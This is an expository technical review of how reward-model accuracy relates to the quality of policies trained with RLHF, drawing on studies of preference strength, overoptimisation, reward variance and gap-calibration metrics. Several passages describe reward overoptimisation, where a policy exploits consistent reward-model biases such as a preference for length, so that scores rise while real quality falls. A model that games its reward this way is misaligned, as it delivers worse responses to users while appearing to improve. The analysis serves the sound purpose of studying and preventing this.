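HelpSteer2-Preference provides the closest test of filtering for reward models. Wang and colleagues' best model before weight extrapolation scored 93.7% on RewardBench. Putting back the 10% of pairs with widely scattered ratings lowered this to 92.7%, and averaging all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it further to 92.3%. Annotators disagreed strongly on the pairs that were put back, so the result favours removing contested labels. It doesn't favour removing slight preferences on which annotators agree, which Wang and colleagues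 kept.

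## Which pairs matter when a language model is trained on the reward?

Touvron and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on pairs of clearly different responses matters most for improving Llama 2's chat model. If they are right, a reward model's poor accuracy on close pairs does little harm. But they report no experiment that isolates the effect. Such an experiment would train a policy with each of two reward models that differ in accuracy only on clear pairs.

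### What a wrong ranking costs

If the reward model picks the worse of two responses from the policy, the user loses the difference in quality. The expected loss per pair is therefore the error rate times the true quality gap. The next table applies this to Llama 2's helpfulness model, using Meta's large training margins as stand-ins for the true gaps. The last column uses the invented 10/20/30/40 mix from earlier.

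| Strength level | Error rate | Assumed gap | Cost per pair | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 19.3% | 3 | 0.58 | 19% |
| Better | 32.5% | 2 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Slightly better | 39.1% | 1 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 45.3% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

This supports only part of Meta's claim. Errors on near-ties do no harm, but errors on "better" pairs do more harm in total than errors on "significantly better" pairs, because the reward model gets "better" pairs wrong much more often.

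The result depends on the assumed gaps. If the gap at the top level were 4, the clearest pairs would have the largest loss, at 0.77 each. The lowest level has no loss only because its gap is assumed to be zero.

Label noise also accounts for part of each error rate, and a model does no harm by disagreeing with a wrong label. Suppose that annotators agree on 80% of "significantly better" pairs and 65% of "slightly better" ones, the rates among OpenAI's researchers, and that pairs within a level are alike. The model would then go against the majority preference on about 10% of the "significantly better" pairs and about 30% of the "slightly better" ones. The harm would be nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.30.

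### When all the candidates are good

In training, the reward model scores whatever the policy currently writes, and a better policy writes more responses that are nearly tied in quality. Suppose that in best-of-N sampling, an early policy writes eight responses with true qualities of 2, 3, 3, 4, 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 and 8.6 out of 10. A later policy writes eight with qualities from 8.0 to 8.7 in steps of 0.1. The table gives the average quality of the response that each reward model picks.

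| Reward model | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 8.60 | 8.70 |
| Right on clear pairs, guesses on close ones | 8.30 | 8.35 |
| Right on clear pairs, wrong on close ones | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Guesses on all pairs | 5.65 | 8.35 |

For the early policy, ranking clear pairs correctly achieves 90% of the possible gain over guessing. It achieves none of the gain for the later policy, because that policy's candidates are all close in quality.

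Consistent mistakes on close pairs are worse than random guesses. For example, a reward model might always score the longest response highest, even when it is slightly worse. One such choice loses only 0.35 points here, but reinforcement learning repeats it thousands of times. Each update makes long responses more common, until the policy may be writing responses far longer than any that annotators compared, and the small error can then become a large one.

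*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how this problem, called overoptimisation, usually develops. The reward model's scores keep rising during training, while human-judged quality rises at first and then often falls.

Rare errors on clear pairs can be just as damaging. Suppose one response in 100 is nonsense that anyone would call significantly worse than the alternatives, but the reward model scores it above everything else. Only about 2% of random test pairs contain exactly one such response, so accuracy falls by about two points at most. But if the reward model picks from 100 responses to each prompt, it will choose nonsense for 63% of prompts.

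### Errors among the best responses

The position of an error in the quality range matters too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal trained policy gives each response the probability

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward model's score. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. Because of the exponential, the highest-scoring responses soon dominate.

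Zhang and colleagues express quality as a percentile among the starting policy's responses, from 0 to 1, and derive a formula for the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy. Consider two reward models that make opposite mistakes. One ranks the better half of responses in exactly the wrong order, and the other does this with the worse half. Both still score every response in the better half above every response in the worse half, so both have 75% accuracy on random pairs. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these win rates:

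| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 90.0% |
| Worse half reversed | 75% | 89.8% |
| Better half reversed | 75% | 59.5% |

Splitting accuracy by the size of the quality gap wouldn't distinguish the two faulty models either, because they misrank pairs with equally large gaps. A pair rated "slightly better" may matter a great deal if both responses are excellent but hardly at all if both are poor. However, the theory assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it excludes biases such as a preference for length.

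Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks. A response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 wrote some rubrics from the prompt alone and revised others using example responses. The "good" examples came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" examples came from several strong models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, with each type of rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version.

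The accuracies below measure how often the rubrics agree with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from the stronger and the weaker Qwen model. Ties count as wrong, which helps explain why some accuracies are under 50%.

| Examples used to revise the rubric | Accuracy, stronger model's responses | Accuracy, weaker model's responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
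| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

The most useful comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair gave higher accuracy on the stronger model's responses, slightly lower accuracy on the weaker model's, and a better trained policy. This fits the theory, but with 1,000 prompts, the 3.6-point gain in accuracy is only about 1.6 standard errors if one treats the two results as separate samples. The diverse examples gave the best policy but not the highest accuracy on strong responses. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiment is also weak evidence about human preferences.

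This is the closest published test of Meta's claim among these studies, but it sorts pairs by the quality of the responses, not by the strength of the preference. People can still strongly prefer one of two good responses. In one medical example, two great responses had the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging. Only one response met it, and a doctor might strongly prefer that one.

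### How well does accuracy predict the trained policy?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each model. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it followed the copy instead of the true reward.

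Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models generally gave better policies, but models with similar accuracy could give quite different ones. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 independent tests.

Wen and colleagues then varied the quality of the responses in the test pairs. For best-of-N sampling, accuracy predicted the result best when the chosen response was of middling quality and the rejected one was poor. For PPO, it did so when the chosen response was of high quality and the rejected one was middling. They attribute the difference to PPO changing the policy more, which means the reward model has to judge higher-quality responses. They ran PPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The PPO result supports testing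 reward models on better responses than a typical benchmark contains, though neither result favours pairs of top-quality responses that are nearly equal.

They also worked out what accuracy should imply if a reward model's score were the true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Let d be the share of a high score that reflects real quality, on average. Their equations then simplify to

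accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

At 60% accuracy d is about 0.10, at 75% it is 0.50, and at 90% it is about 0.90. A policy trained with a 60% accurate model would therefore get only about a tenth of the improvement indicated by the model's scores. The trained models didn't all follow this curve. When one model served as the true reward, true quality hardly fell under heavy optimisation, but with another it fell for nearly all the copies, even at similar accuracy. Random noise can't explain that fall, so some of the errors must have been consistent enough for the optimisation to exploit.

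Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions, using PPO and reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped the reward models' training at different points, which gave accuracies of 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. The best policies came from reward models with accuracies below the top of each range.

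Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with three other reward models, and these judges are a serious weakness of the study. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, less than a point above the best models used in training, so an apparent advantage for a moderately accurate model could partly come from the judge's errors. The accuracy figures also measure binary classification, which isn't always the same as ranking a pair. The experiment suggests that developers can't pick the best reward model by accuracy alone, but not that they should prefer a less accurate one.

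A benchmark can also predict best-of-N results reasonably well without the clearest pairs. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to score responses on a five-point scale and kept only pairs whose scores differed by less than 2.5. Its rankings of reward models matched their best-of-N performance on other benchmarks better than RewardBench's rankings did. This advantage may come from RMB's wider range of real prompts rather than from leaving out the clearest pairs.

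### Why the size of the score gap matters

Best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest score, regardless of the margin. Sun, Shen and Ton therefore argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, but show that it isn't always optimal for policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

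Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average, and the push is larger the further above average they score. If a policy writes two responses equally often, a score gap of 1.5 pushes it towards the higher-scoring one 15 times as strongly as a gap of 0.1, but pairs with either gap count equally towards accuracy.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, which is half the average squared score gap between two responses drawn from the policy. In the example, the variance is 0.56 for the larger gap and 0.0025 for the smaller one. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound grows as the variance shrinks, doubling when the variance falls to an eighth. This matters for close pairs because a well-calibrated reward model gives them small score gaps. As a policy's responses become more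 alike in quality, it learns more slowly, even from a perfect reward model.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small public language model, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for human preferences. Five reward models learned from different proportions of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but separated the scores very little. The researchers put all the models' scores on the same scale, so a difference in variance isn't just a difference in units. Four of the six had these properties:

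| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The published rank correlations imply that the half-and-half model ranked first of the six, the perfectly accurate one fifth and the one trained only on UltraFeedback last. The first and last models differ by less than half a point in accuracy on UltraFeedback, so they would have looked equal on an ordinary test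 set.

The negative correlation with accuracy is largely a result of the experiment's design. The perfectly accurate model is artificial, and among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together. High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match. Razin and colleagues also found that after longer training with an imperfect model, true quality levels off sooner and may fall.

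The formula for the ideal trained policy shows how order and gap size combine. When optimisation has only just begun, the gain in true quality is approximately

gain ≈ (1 / 2β) × average of (score gap × true gap),

taken over pairs of the starting policy's responses. Correctly ranked pairs add to the gain and misranked pairs subtract from it. If the score gaps equal the assumed true gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0, pairs at the four strength levels contribute 9, 4, 1 and 0. Under the 10/20/30/40 mix, the clearest tenth of pairs would supply 45% of the gain. This is a better argument for Meta's claim than the simple cost calculation, but it holds only at the beginning. As optimisation continues, the policy writes fewer poor responses and the order of the best ones matters more.

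### Measuring whether the gaps are right

Large reward gaps are hard to estimate from choices alone. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 means that 99.3% of people prefer the better response, and a gap of 8 means that 99.97% do. The two would be hard to distinguish with a few thousand labels. *ResponseRank* therefore also uses signals of preference strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered, and introduces a separate measure of whether a model has learned the gaps.

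The measure is called the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). For each pair of responses, one takes the absolute difference in true quality and the absolute difference in predicted score, and then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two across all pairs. A value of 1 means that the predicted gaps are proportional to the true ones, apart from a possible constant, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Here is an invented example with three responses:

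| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Accuracy | PDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 1 | 4 | | |
| Model 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 100% | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0% | 1 |

Model 2 ranks everything correctly but gives almost the same score to B and C, which differ greatly in quality. Model 3 gets every gap right even though all its rankings are wrong, so the PDC is useful only alongside accuracy.

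The PDC can't replace reward variance either. Dividing all of a model's scores by 100 leaves the PDC unchanged, but the policy would then learn much more slowly unless the developer rescaled the scores. The bigger practical problem is that computing the PDC requires the true quality of each response, which is known in simulations but not in real preference data. *ResponseRank* proposes an approximation for real data. Where annotators have rated preference strength, developers could also check whether score gaps grow with the ratings.
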